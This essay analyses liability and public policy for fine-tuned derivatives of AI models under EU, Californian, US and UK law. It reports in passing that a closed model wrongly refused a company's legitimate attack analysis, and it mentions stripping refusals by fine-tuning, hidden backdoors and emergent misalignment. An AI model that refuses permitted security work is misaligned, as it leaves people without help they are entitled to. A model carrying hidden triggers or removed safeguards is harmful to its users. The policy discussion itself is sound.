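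The amendment also covers developers who turn someone else's AI system into a "high-risk" one, such as a tool for ranking job applicants. The original provider must tell them about known limitations and failure modes and give them access for testing. If one hiring tool revealed a bias in the original system, the provider would have to warn other developers who had made the same kind of change. This would be useful after an incident, but the rules for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027 for hiring and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A provider can also avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

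From 2 December 2026, a new rule prohibits providers from supplying systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It also prohibits other systems that foreseeably produce such images "without requiring significant technical modification" if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct reported misuse. Which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, including whether it was open source. The developer of an image generator would therefore have to respond to reports about its own system, but probably would not be in breach just because someone had retrained a copy to undress people in photos.

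### Who compensates the injured person

The European Union's new directive on defective products governs who pays damages. The AI Act does not, and the Commission's guidelines expressly do not apply to liability law. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, according to a correction published in May 2026. Under it, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer.

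If other safety rules define a substantial modification for that type of product, their definition applies. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. This test does not depend on the amount of computing used, so fine-tuning a model on ten examples to remove its refusals could qualify.

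Because whether a change is substantial depends partly on whether the developer foresaw it, someone who removed the refusals from the open-weight model gpt-oss could cite OpenAI's worst-case study to argue that the change was not substantial. A court might well reject this argument, particularly because anyone who develops a product or presents it under their own name can count as a manufacturer even if the change was not substantial. But the wording still gives careful developers an unfortunate reason to write narrower risk assessments.

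A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. A garage that replaces a car's brakes can easily show this if the airbag later fails. But after full fine-tuning, there may be no unaffected part of the model. Even a LoRA adapter, which leaves the base weights unchanged, changes how the whole model behaves.

A sensible court would probably consider the models' behaviour instead of their weights. For example, the supplier of the nursing model could show that the base model recommends the same wrong dose, which would be good evidence that fine-tuning had not caused the defect. This defence would probably fail if the base model answered correctly.

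The upstream developer can also be liable if the defect already existed when it released the base model. The injured person can then claim the full amount from either company, and the two can dispute their shares afterwards. If a patient is owed €200,000 and the fine-tuner is a bankrupt start-up, the upstream developer has to pay all of it. It cannot reduce that amount by showing that the fine-tuner's mistake contributed to the injury.

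The extent of the upstream developer's responsibility depends on what the directive calls the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control if it authorises or consents to a modification, or if it can still supply updates. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers clearly meets both conditions. It could not defend itself by showing that the defect arose only during a customer's fine-tuning, or that the model was safe until it needed an update the company failed to provide.

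Whether publishing weights counts as consent is much less clear. Gemma 4's licence, Apache 2.0, expressly lets anyone modify the model, so an injured person could argue that Google authorised every derivative. Google could point to recital 18 of the European Union's directive, which says that making it technically possible to add a component is not consent. But that recital is about components, and a licence gives permission, which goes further than making something technically possible. The directive does not rule out treating Google as controlling thousands of models it has never heard of, though that would be a strange result.

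### Free and open-source models

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to a public repository does not by itself count as commercial. A student who publishes a fine-tuned model on Hugging Face as a hobby is therefore normally exempt, assuming courts treat openly licensed weights as open-source software.

If a pharmacy chain builds the student's model into its app, the chain, not the student, is liable for the model's defects. An injured customer can still get compensation, and the chain has a reason to test what it downloads. If a patient runs the student's model at home, the patient may have nobody to claim from unless the defect came from the base model and its developer is liable.

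A free model can still count as commercial, because the directive covers products that a company supplies free of charge in the course of business. Google charges nothing for Gemma 4 but sells cloud services on which customers can run it, so a court could well decide that the exemption does not apply. The law would then exempt most hobbyists but not the large companies whose models they modify. That seems roughly right, since the companies can better afford to test a model and insure against claims.

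### California

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that dealt directly with derivatives, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. A "covered model derivative" could be an unmodified copy of such a model, a copy combined with other software, or a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A version fine-tuned above that threshold, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become a separate covered model, with the fine-tuner as its developer.

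The threshold was a fixed number of operations. For the smallest covered model, it equalled 30 per cent of the original computing, close to the EU's threshold of one third. For a base model trained with 10²⁷ operations, it would have been only 3 per cent.

The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent its model and the derivatives from causing or enabling critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. It would also have had to be able to shut down the model and every derivative under its control. This requirement did not cover copies on other people's machines. Supporters of open models objected that a developer cannot foresee what strangers will do with its weights. Newsom gave a different reason for vetoing the bill, which was that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models and could have missed smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous.

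The California laws now in force are much milder. SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Later fine-tuning counts towards that total, but the law applies only to developers that use this much computing themselves, so someone who lightly fine-tunes a frontier model has no duties under it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a single overdose after bad advice from a fine-tuned version of their model would not normally qualify.

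Another law, AB 2013, took effect on the same date and covers far more fine-tuners. It requires anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians to publish a summary of its training data, and it expressly includes people who substantially modify a system by fine-tuning it. If fine-tuners complied, it would be much easier to find other models trained on a poisoned dataset.

A third law, AB 316, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants keep their other defences, so a fine-tuner can still blame the base model and the upstream developer can still blame the fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, which also focuses on large developers, takes effect in January 2027. None of these laws lets a state withdraw a model because a related model caused harm.

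### Keeping the upstream developer responsible

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states that the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, would treat the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer. Responsibility would move to a fine-tuner only if the fine-tuning changed the model in a way that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and if that change was the proximate cause of the harm. This exception would never cover routine fine-tuning or any change that the developer should have known its release would make possible. The developer would have to prove that the exception applied.

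The institute's main argument is that frontier developers control the training data, test results and design choices that determine whether a model is safe, yet use contracts to pass liability to customers who can do little about it. The bill would void any contract that required a customer to cover the developer's liability. It would also let an injured person claim the full amount from any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. The court would then divide the cost among those parties according to each one's contribution, access to information and proximity to the harm.

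This seems reasonable for a hosted model, because the developer can see the fine-tuning and switch off the result. It is much harsher on developers of open-weight models. They all now know that somebody will remove the safeguards soon after release, so the exception would hardly ever protect them when someone deliberately made their model dangerous. An injured person would still have to show that the original model was defective, but one factor is how well its safeguards resist removal by fine-tuning, and no open-weight model does well on that. The bill would also apply to models released before it passed, which their developers can no longer withdraw.

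The bill could also affect small fine-tuners more than its title suggests. It defines a frontier model mainly by its abilities, covering any model that can handle at least two kinds of mental task and could cause death or serious injury without meaningful human control. Many ordinary chat models might meet that test, and anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" such a model counts as a frontier developer. A start-up could be liable for an entire award and then have to recover most of it from a much larger company.

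Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues instead that courts should rely mainly on negligence, so that a developer would normally have to pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care. One of Ramakrishnan's reasons is that negligence takes more account of benefits to other people. This is especially important for open weights, because thousands of people can build useful derivatives without paying the upstream developer. If the developer had to pay for the harm but received little of the benefit, it would probably publish too few models.

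The drawback is that an injured person would have to prove carelessness, which is difficult when a large company holds the evidence. Ramakrishnan would relax this requirement when a model clearly behaves less safely than people may legitimately expect, or does something closely resembling a serious wrong committed by a person. A jury could then consider the case without further proof of what the developer did wrong.

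### Making the fine-tuner responsible

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration" because it can change what a model can do, how risky it is and where it is suitable. Under Zhang's proposal, liability would depend on who could control the change. Fine-tuners would have a duty of care throughout fine-tuning, separate liability for the data they used, and duties to disclose risks and keep records. They would be liable for new capabilities that a reasonable developer should have foreseen, even if they did not foresee them.

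This fits GPT-4chan well, because Yannic Kilcher chose the posts that made the model abusive and EleutherAI had no part in that choice. The records would also help an investigator quickly find out whether the base model or the new data caused the harm.

But a fine-tuner's control is often limited. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, they did not expect it to praise Nazis. Now that they have published the result, a court could decide that other developers should foresee it, which would be fair to a large company but would demand a lot of a student. And if a base model already contained a backdoor, the fine-tuner would have had very little chance of finding it. Zhang's approach could make it too easy for upstream developers to blame others unless those developers were also responsible for faults that fine-tuning merely failed to remove.

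### Sharing the work

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2026), propose dividing compliance between the upstream developer and the fine-tuner. The upstream developer would test the base model on standard benchmarks and document its known risks. The fine-tuner would test the modified model in the setting where people will use it. Regulators would consider both how much computing a modification took and whether it introduced or increased a risk when deciding if it was substantial. A fine-tuner who made a substantial modification would become both a provider under the AI Act and a manufacturer under the product liability rules.

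They also recommend keeping a copy of the base model so investigators can give both versions the same request. In one of their hypothetical cases, a fine-tuned model falsely accuses a law professor of a crime because its new training data contained several reports of similar accusations at the same institution. If the base model makes no such accusation, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. If Gemma's false story about Senator Blackburn had first appeared in a derivative, the same comparison would have pointed to Google, because Gemma itself produced the story.

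The comparison is less reliable when fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals or causes emergent misalignment, because a base model that passes every test can still be prone to these problems. Hacker and Holweg consider it reasonable to attribute a fault to the fine-tuning if the base model behaves well under standard test conditions. That approach could understate the upstream developer's responsibility when many fine-tuners have run into the same problem.

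Hacker and Holweg's test for substantial modifications is better than one based on computing alone, but harder to use. A student can calculate that fine-tuning a model used 0.0007 per cent of the computing used to train the original, but would find it much harder to know whether the fine-tuning increased a risk. Hacker and Holweg would also simplify compliance for small companies without reducing their liability, and create a database of general-purpose models and their modifications. People publish so many derivatives that the database would need to collect most entries automatically or leave out minor changes.

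### Whether open-source developers deserve an exemption

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) argues that releasing a model openly should not exempt its developer from liability. Choi compares such an exemption to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits by people they had injured. Giving the public something valuable does not remove the usual reasons for requiring care, so a free clinic still has to sterilise its needles.

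The comparison is strongest for a large company that publishes a model partly to attract customers. It is weaker for a hobbyist, who, unlike a clinic, does not know who uses the model and probably has no insurance. Even the threat of a weak lawsuit could persuade a hobbyist to stop publishing models. One reply is that reasonable care would require very little of someone who fine-tunes a model to summarise recipes, but might require much more of someone who publishes a model that gives medical advice.

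The main alternative is the EU's rule, which exempts non-commercial developers and holds the business that uses their model liable. This protects volunteers and usually leaves the injured person with someone to sue, but it does not help them if no business was involved. Choi's rule would cover that case, at least in theory, although a judgment against an anonymous uploader with no money would achieve little.

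### What an upstream developer would do after one derivative causes harm

Suppose a fine-tuned model recommends a dangerous dose, a patient dies, and the base model's developer does not yet know whether the base model is at fault. The developer's reasons to act would depend on which liability rule applied.

| Rule or proposal | If it hosts the derivatives | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
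| EU AI Act | Investigate and report the death if the base poses systemic risk and may have contributed; otherwise the model rules require little | The same, with much less information about the derivative |
| EU product liability | Fix or suspend siblings with the same defect, because it still controls them | Publish a corrected version and look for evidence that fine-tuning caused the defect |
| California's SB 53 | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
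| Future of Life Institute | Test the siblings, warn customers, keep records and suspend doubtful models | Warn users, take down the official copy and think harder about publishing the next model |
| Zhang | Establish whether it or the customer controlled the change | Point to the fine-tuner's data and choices |
| Hacker and Holweg | Compare the base and the derivative, and share the result | Test the base and ask the fine-tuner to test the derivative |
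| Choi | Take the same care as before, since this proposal concerns open release | Take reasonable care, with no exemption for having given the model away |

The Future of Life Institute's bill would probably lead to the broadest restrictions. A company that hosts a hundred fine-tuned versions of a model, and might have to pay for harm caused by any of them, would be tempted to suspend them all, even those that only sort emails. Zhang's rule could have the opposite effect, because a developer that expects the fine-tuner to pay has less reason to check whether other versions are dangerous.

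Liability can also discourage a developer from testing whether related models share a fault. Suppose Google tested forty Gemma derivatives after a fatal dosing error and found that twelve gave the same wrong dose. If Google didn't restrict those twelve and another patient died, the results would be strong evidence against it, and a court could order Google to disclose them under the EU directive. If Google had never run the tests, it would have no results to disclose. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious weakness of relying on lawsuits, because society depends heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their own models. He concludes that regulation before any harm occurs is urgently needed.

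Some of these rules reduce the problem. The Future of Life Institute's bill would require developers to keep test results and incident reports for six years, and courts could draw conclusions from missing records. A developer could also be liable for failing to warn about a risk it didn't know about but should have. But it is hard to prove what a company would have found if it had looked. It would be simpler to require the upstream developer, after a credible report of serious harm, to put the same questions to the base model and publish the results within a week or two. For a wrong dose, this would take an afternoon. The makers of other derivatives would then learn whether they had a reason to test their own models.

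## What public policies could restrict derivatives, and what are the arguments?

A government could restrict derivatives based on where their base model came from, their purpose, their test results, or where people get them. No current American or British policy seems designed for the relatives of a harmful model. Rules based on origin cover the most derivatives but apply mostly without regard to whether a model has a fault. Rules based on test results are much better at separating safe models from dangerous ones, though no government could test every derivative.

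Each policy can be judged by whether it would cover the models with the fault, spare those without it, work on copies people have already downloaded, and let the maker of a restricted model appeal.

### Restriction by origin

The American debate over Chinese models became much more heated in July 2026. On 16 July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored near the top of industry benchmarks and was much cheaper than comparable American models. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. US officials accused the company of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5 without permission, which it denied. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought the timing made it unlikely that Fable 5 had contributed.

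Officials had considered restrictions before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The department also drafted rules against Chinese open models using its powers over domestic supply chains, while security agencies considered a public warning. The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation stopped all these plans.

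K3 revived proposals for restrictions on Chinese developers. The options included sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The administration backed off after technology companies objected. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had meanwhile said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for firms that covertly copied American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

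By mid-November 2026 the US government had not restricted Chinese models in the private sector. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story, reports that officials were considering making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report with 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees also want an "AI bill of materials", presumably a list of the models and other components in a product.

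### Would these measures cover an American fine-tune?

The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved. The answer would affect many models, because the Chinese model family Qwen alone is the base of roughly 40 per cent of new derivatives on Hugging Face, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

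| Measure | Status | Would it cover an American fine-tune of a Chinese base? |
|---|---|---|
| Order removing DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies | In force | Yes, if the base is DeepSeek's and an agency or its contractor uses the model |
| Entity List | Considered | Probably not directly |
| Sanctions on the Chinese developer | Considered | Mainly if the fine-tuner has to deal with that developer |
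| Ban on cloud companies dealing with Chinese developers | Considered | Probably not, if an American company supplies the model |
| Hosts guarantee security and accept liability | Dropped in 2025, discussed again in 2026 | Depends on the definition of a Chinese model |
| Public disclosure | Under consideration | Depends on whether companies must disclose the base |
| Ban in federal systems and contracts | Recommended by the House committees | Depends on the definition of "developed" in China |

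The Entity List restricts exports to a company. Axios reports that adding a laboratory to the list would effectively cut off American access to its models, but this seems too strong for weights that are already public. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, is already on the list, and the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have still integrated its models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

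The effect of sanctions would depend partly on the model's licence. A large American company that sells access to a K3 derivative needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, which sanctions would probably make impossible. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence, so an American company can fine-tune and sell it without contacting Zhipu. Sanctions could therefore prevent the sale of a harmless K3 derivative but not of a dangerous GLM-5.2 derivative.

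The DeepSeek order is the clearest example of a restriction that also covers a model's derivatives. The Department of Homeland Security issued it on 24 July 2026 and made it public in October. It requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's own products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports. Many federal contractors must look for such products in their work and report any they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have their own DeepSeek orders, which Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes as narrower. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according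 to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

Even this wording leaves some cases unclear. If an American company trains a Llama model on DeepSeek's outputs, the result contains none of DeepSeek's weights, and it is hard to say whether the company used a "DeepSeek implementation". Cursor's Composer 2 falls outside the order because it is derived from Kimi, and DeepSeek is the only Chinese model the order names, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*.

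The department's reasons also apply much more to DeepSeek's own app than to derivatives. It was concerned that DeepSeek stores data in China, collects personal information from people who open accounts, and could pass users' prompts to the Chinese government. An American fine-tune that runs on an agency's own servers doesn't need to send DeepSeek anything. The department added that the models themselves might contain malware or other security flaws. That concern could apply to a derivative, but the research the department cited had found flaws in the iPhone app.

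### Is origin a good reason?

The best argument for restricting models by origin is that tests may miss a deliberately hidden fault. The House committees warn that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and that people can adapt and rename a model until its source is hard to trace. Waiting can also be expensive. After years of warnings about the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace their equipment in American networks.

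*Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites the Commerce Department's 2024 ban on the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky as a precedent. The department acted because Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, regardless of how well its software worked. But antivirus software has privileged access to a computer, and its maker can change it with every update. A downloaded model stays the same until its user changes it, so any danger from the developer must already be in the weights.

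Derivatives may inherit some dangers from the original model. The same article cites research by the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts mentioned topics that are politically sensitive in China. Anyone with a derivative's weights can test for this flaw, but a backdoor with an unknown trigger is much harder to find. The argument for restricting models by origin is therefore strongest where a backdoor could do the most harm, such as in models that write code for banks or power companies, and weakest for a model that sorts emails.

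An origin rule also misses faults in models from countries it doesn't target, such as GPT-4chan, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Gemma. And much of the case against Moonshot concerns how it allegedly built K3. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points out that the government's complaints were about fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips. An American who fine-tunes K3 has done neither of these things.

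The DeepSeek order allows some appeals. Under the same law, a company affected by a proposed order has 30 days to respond and can challenge a final order in a federal appeals court within 60 days, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. Agencies can also request exceptions, and the department must review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The options are less clear for an American start-up that has fine-tuned a DeepSeek model and has good evidence that its version is safe. The agency that uses the model would probably have to request an exception on its behalf.

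There is no way to appeal informal pressure. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". No law required Cursor to do this, and nobody had to show that Composer 2 had a fault.

### Restriction by purpose

British legislators took almost the opposite approach to models that produce images of child sexual abuse. The Crime and Policing Bill, as the House of Commons passed it in June 2025, criminalises making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create such images. The offence applies regardless of the nationality of the base model's developer, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison.

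Someone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 to produce these images would commit the offence. The base model's developers would not, because they made it for general use, even though David Thiel thought it could produce such images too. The millions of people who use the base model or its other derivatives for ordinary pictures would be unaffected.

Because possession is a crime, the offence also covers copies on people's own computers, which most other policies leave legal. The police still have to find these copies. An accused person gets a criminal trial, which requires a higher standard of proof than any regulator or model hub would use.

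Purpose can be hard to prove. A model fine-tuned on adult pornography might produce illegal images even if its maker never intended this. Prosecutors would probably have to rely on the training images, the model's name or how its maker advertised it. The EU's new rule on such images avoids part of this problem because it does not depend only on intent.

A strict law can also make it harder to check sibling models. A model hub might have to create illegal images to test whether a model's derivatives can produce child sexual abuse images. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection organisations run such tests.

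The approach works for child abuse images because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to build a model for making them. A similar offence for removing a model's refusals would be much harder to justify, since security researchers do this too. Such offences would also not help with harms that developers did not intend, such as Google's Gemma accusing a senator of rape, or a model fine-tuned to advise nurses getting doses wrong.

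### Restriction by test result

*Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes that every capable model, American or Chinese, should have to pass safety tests before companies can offer it in the United States. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. A regulator could withdraw a model if later testing revealed a flaw. China already screens models before public release, though mainly for forbidden content.

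In its published position, quoted in *Regulate, Don't Ban*, Anthropic opposes a "blanket ban on open-weights models" and favours mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. It also wants policies to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. The article objects that officials could use unproven claims of distillation to ban Chinese models while sparing American ones. It argues that companies with intellectual property complaints should take them to the US International Trade Commission.

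Testing could be fairer than a rule based on origin. A ban on Chinese models would treat Kimi K3 and Zhipu's newest open-weight model alike, although their hacking abilities appear to differ. In July, the British and American government testing bodies found that K3 was significantly less capable at hacking than other frontier models. In September, according to the House committees, an American developer reported that Zhipu's model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted that April because of its hacking ability.

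It is less clear how such a system would treat derivatives. The regulator would miss faults introduced by fine-tuning if a base model's pass covered all its descendants, but it could not keep up if every derivative needed its own pass. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, robust capacity. Qwen models gain about 200 derivatives a day, or 73,000 a year, so spending the whole budget on these derivatives would allow about $820 for each.

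A more practical rule would require a worst-case test of the base model before release. It would require a test of a derivative only if its maker had trained it for something dangerous or an incident gave a specific reason to suspect that derivative.

The choice of test could also bring back a rule based on origin. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests measuring resistance to jailbreaks, the presence of backdoors and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", and predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. Users can remove any open-weight model's refusals, so a strict test of refusals under attack would exclude American open models as well. The ideological test might be sensible for a search engine, but a Qwen derivative that checks invoices could easily fail it without endangering its users.

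Testing can be quick, but the results may not be published promptly. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by someone who had worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department, gives a first-hand account of CAISI testing DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. A regulator that suspended a model's siblings during testing would therefore need deadlines for both finishing the tests and publishing the results.

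Testing is voluntary under the White House's AI framework, and companies can submit closed models for government review before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the text explicitly rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after release, and the White House does not plan to publish the framework. The framework therefore gives the government no basis for withdrawing an open-weight base model or its derivatives after an incident.

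### Export controls

Export controls can sharply restrict access to a closed model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Lawfare calls this the first American export control on an AI model itself, as opposed to chips.

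An order like the one in June could switch off every hosted derivative of a model in a day. But the June order was very blunt, because even American customers lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. The model returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. The government never officially published the order, and those customers had no obvious way to contest it.

On 13 June Zhipu released GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone could download. The US government could do very little about that with its own export controls. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported that the administration's January 2025 rule applied to certain closed weights. The rule excluded published weights, according to the LessWrong post *The open weight paradox*. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule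 Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule that replaced it requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre that will give companies from China and some other countries access to more than the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100s. This could slow the training of the next large Chinese base model, but it would hardly affect derivatives because fine-tuning needs little computing power.

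China may restrict its own models too. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and immediately began requiring companies to register covered exports, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft's thresholds include 10²⁶ training operations and two trillion parameters. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold, with 2.8 trillion. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, they could reduce the number of new Chinese base models. They could also delay repairs, because Moonshot might need permission to publish a corrected K3.

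### Duties on hosts and hubs

Hosts and hubs are probably the best place to enforce a rule about derivatives, because they are much easier for a regulator to find than the people who upload fine-tuned models.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* recommends using the Commerce Department's supply-chain powers to bar American companies from hosting certain Chinese models. Test results would determine which models, developers and uses the ban covered. The article also shows that some hosts now do little checking. Microsoft says in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves the safety assessment to customers.

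The 2025 draft order would have gone much further by requiring hosts to guarantee security. No host can guarantee that a model contains no backdoor, so most would probably have dropped every model the order covered, including ones they had tested carefully. A more reasonable duty would require a host to test the affected models after a credible warning, tell its customers what it found and suspend the models that failed. The host could still be liable if it ignored the warning.

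Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, and distributors for recording a model's origin and checking that nobody had tampered with its files. Companies that build products would be responsible for what those products can access and do, and users for deliberate misuse. Better records of origin would make it much easier to find other models derived from the same base as a faulty one.

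Strict rules may also push people towards places with no oversight. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) predicts that if governments restrict open models without providing supervised alternatives, people will turn to informal channels and foreign providers. One piece of evidence is a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. That suggests people often ignore bans at work, but it does not show that banning a dangerous derivative would increase harm. Some casual users would choose another model.

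Gomes would instead build controls into computer chips to record or limit what people run on them. In theory, these controls could restrict even downloaded copies of a model. But the chips people already own lack them, and Gomes acknowledges the threat to civil liberties. A government could use the same controls to block derivatives that it dislikes but that aren't dangerous.

### How the options compare

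| What triggers the restriction | Does it reach models with the fault? | Does it spare the others? | Does it work on downloaded copies? | Can makers appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Only in the countries or companies it names | No | Only where a government can order deletion, as in its own agencies | The named company can; a fine-tuner may not be able to |
| Purpose | Only if someone intended the harm | Mostly | Yes in law, but police must find them | Yes, in a criminal court |
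| Test result | Yes, if the test measures the fault | Mostly | No | Yes, if the rules allow a retest |
| Export of a closed model | Yes | No, in the June case | There are normally none | Customers had no clear route in the June case |
| Hosting or distribution | Yes, once someone identifies the fault | Depends on what hosts must do | No | Only if the rules require it |

Governments can combine these approaches. Tests could identify dangerous derivatives, and hosts could then suspend only those. Purpose would still be a better basis for punishing someone who deliberately built an abusive model.

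### Should governments be able to block a release?

Preventing the publication of a base model would also prevent all its derivatives, good and bad. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. According to CBS News, the companies accepted in their letter that such models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that they help defenders, make AI more transparent and let more people find and fix flaws. In a separate letter, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies cited a survey in which nearly half of founders used open-weight models in their products. The signatories argued that a ban on foreign models would raise American start-ups' costs while competitors abroad kept access.

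The Hugging Face break-in supports the point about defenders. When the company tried to analyse the attack with a closed American model, the model's safeguards wrongly classified the work as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A ban on the GLM family would have taken away the tool that worked. Developers of closed models could reduce this problem by loosening restrictions for trusted security teams, though a company under attack may not have time to apply for access.

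Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed that open weights make developing safeguards easier and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. Derivatives give his view some support because, although outsiders may well find a flaw in an open model sooner, its developer cannot repair the thousands of versions that other people have already made from it.

The main argument for letting governments block releases is that publication is irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* proposes requiring developers to demonstrate safety before release. The House committees' proposals concern who may use Chinese models, but their report contains some of the best evidence for going further. The committees found that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model with a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cite public reports that an attacker breached several South Korean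 banks with a tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

Buytaert would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open model was dangerous enough. The report about Zhipu's hacking abilities, published two months later, might change that. But the US government cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model. It could stop American hosts from offering the model, but that would affect ordinary businesses much more than a criminal with a copy.

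Commercial interests are involved throughout this debate. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called it a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models that compete with free ones, while Nvidia sells chips to people running either kind. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* presents government favouritism toward one kind of model as a bigger concern than the security of open models. These interests are a good reason to want published test results from someone who sells neither models nor chips, though they don't make either side's arguments wrong.

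### The free-speech objection

An American law that required permission to publish weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that block speech before it is published. In the 1990s, the State Department used its export rules to refuse Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, permission to share an encryption program. According to Lawfare, Bernstein sued, and a federal district court held that the program's source code was speech.

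Another Lawfare essay argues that there is a clear, though contestable, case that language models are "pure speech" because of how people make them and what they are made of. If so, courts would apply strict scrutiny to a restriction, and the government would have to show a compelling reason for it and restrict no more speech than necessary.

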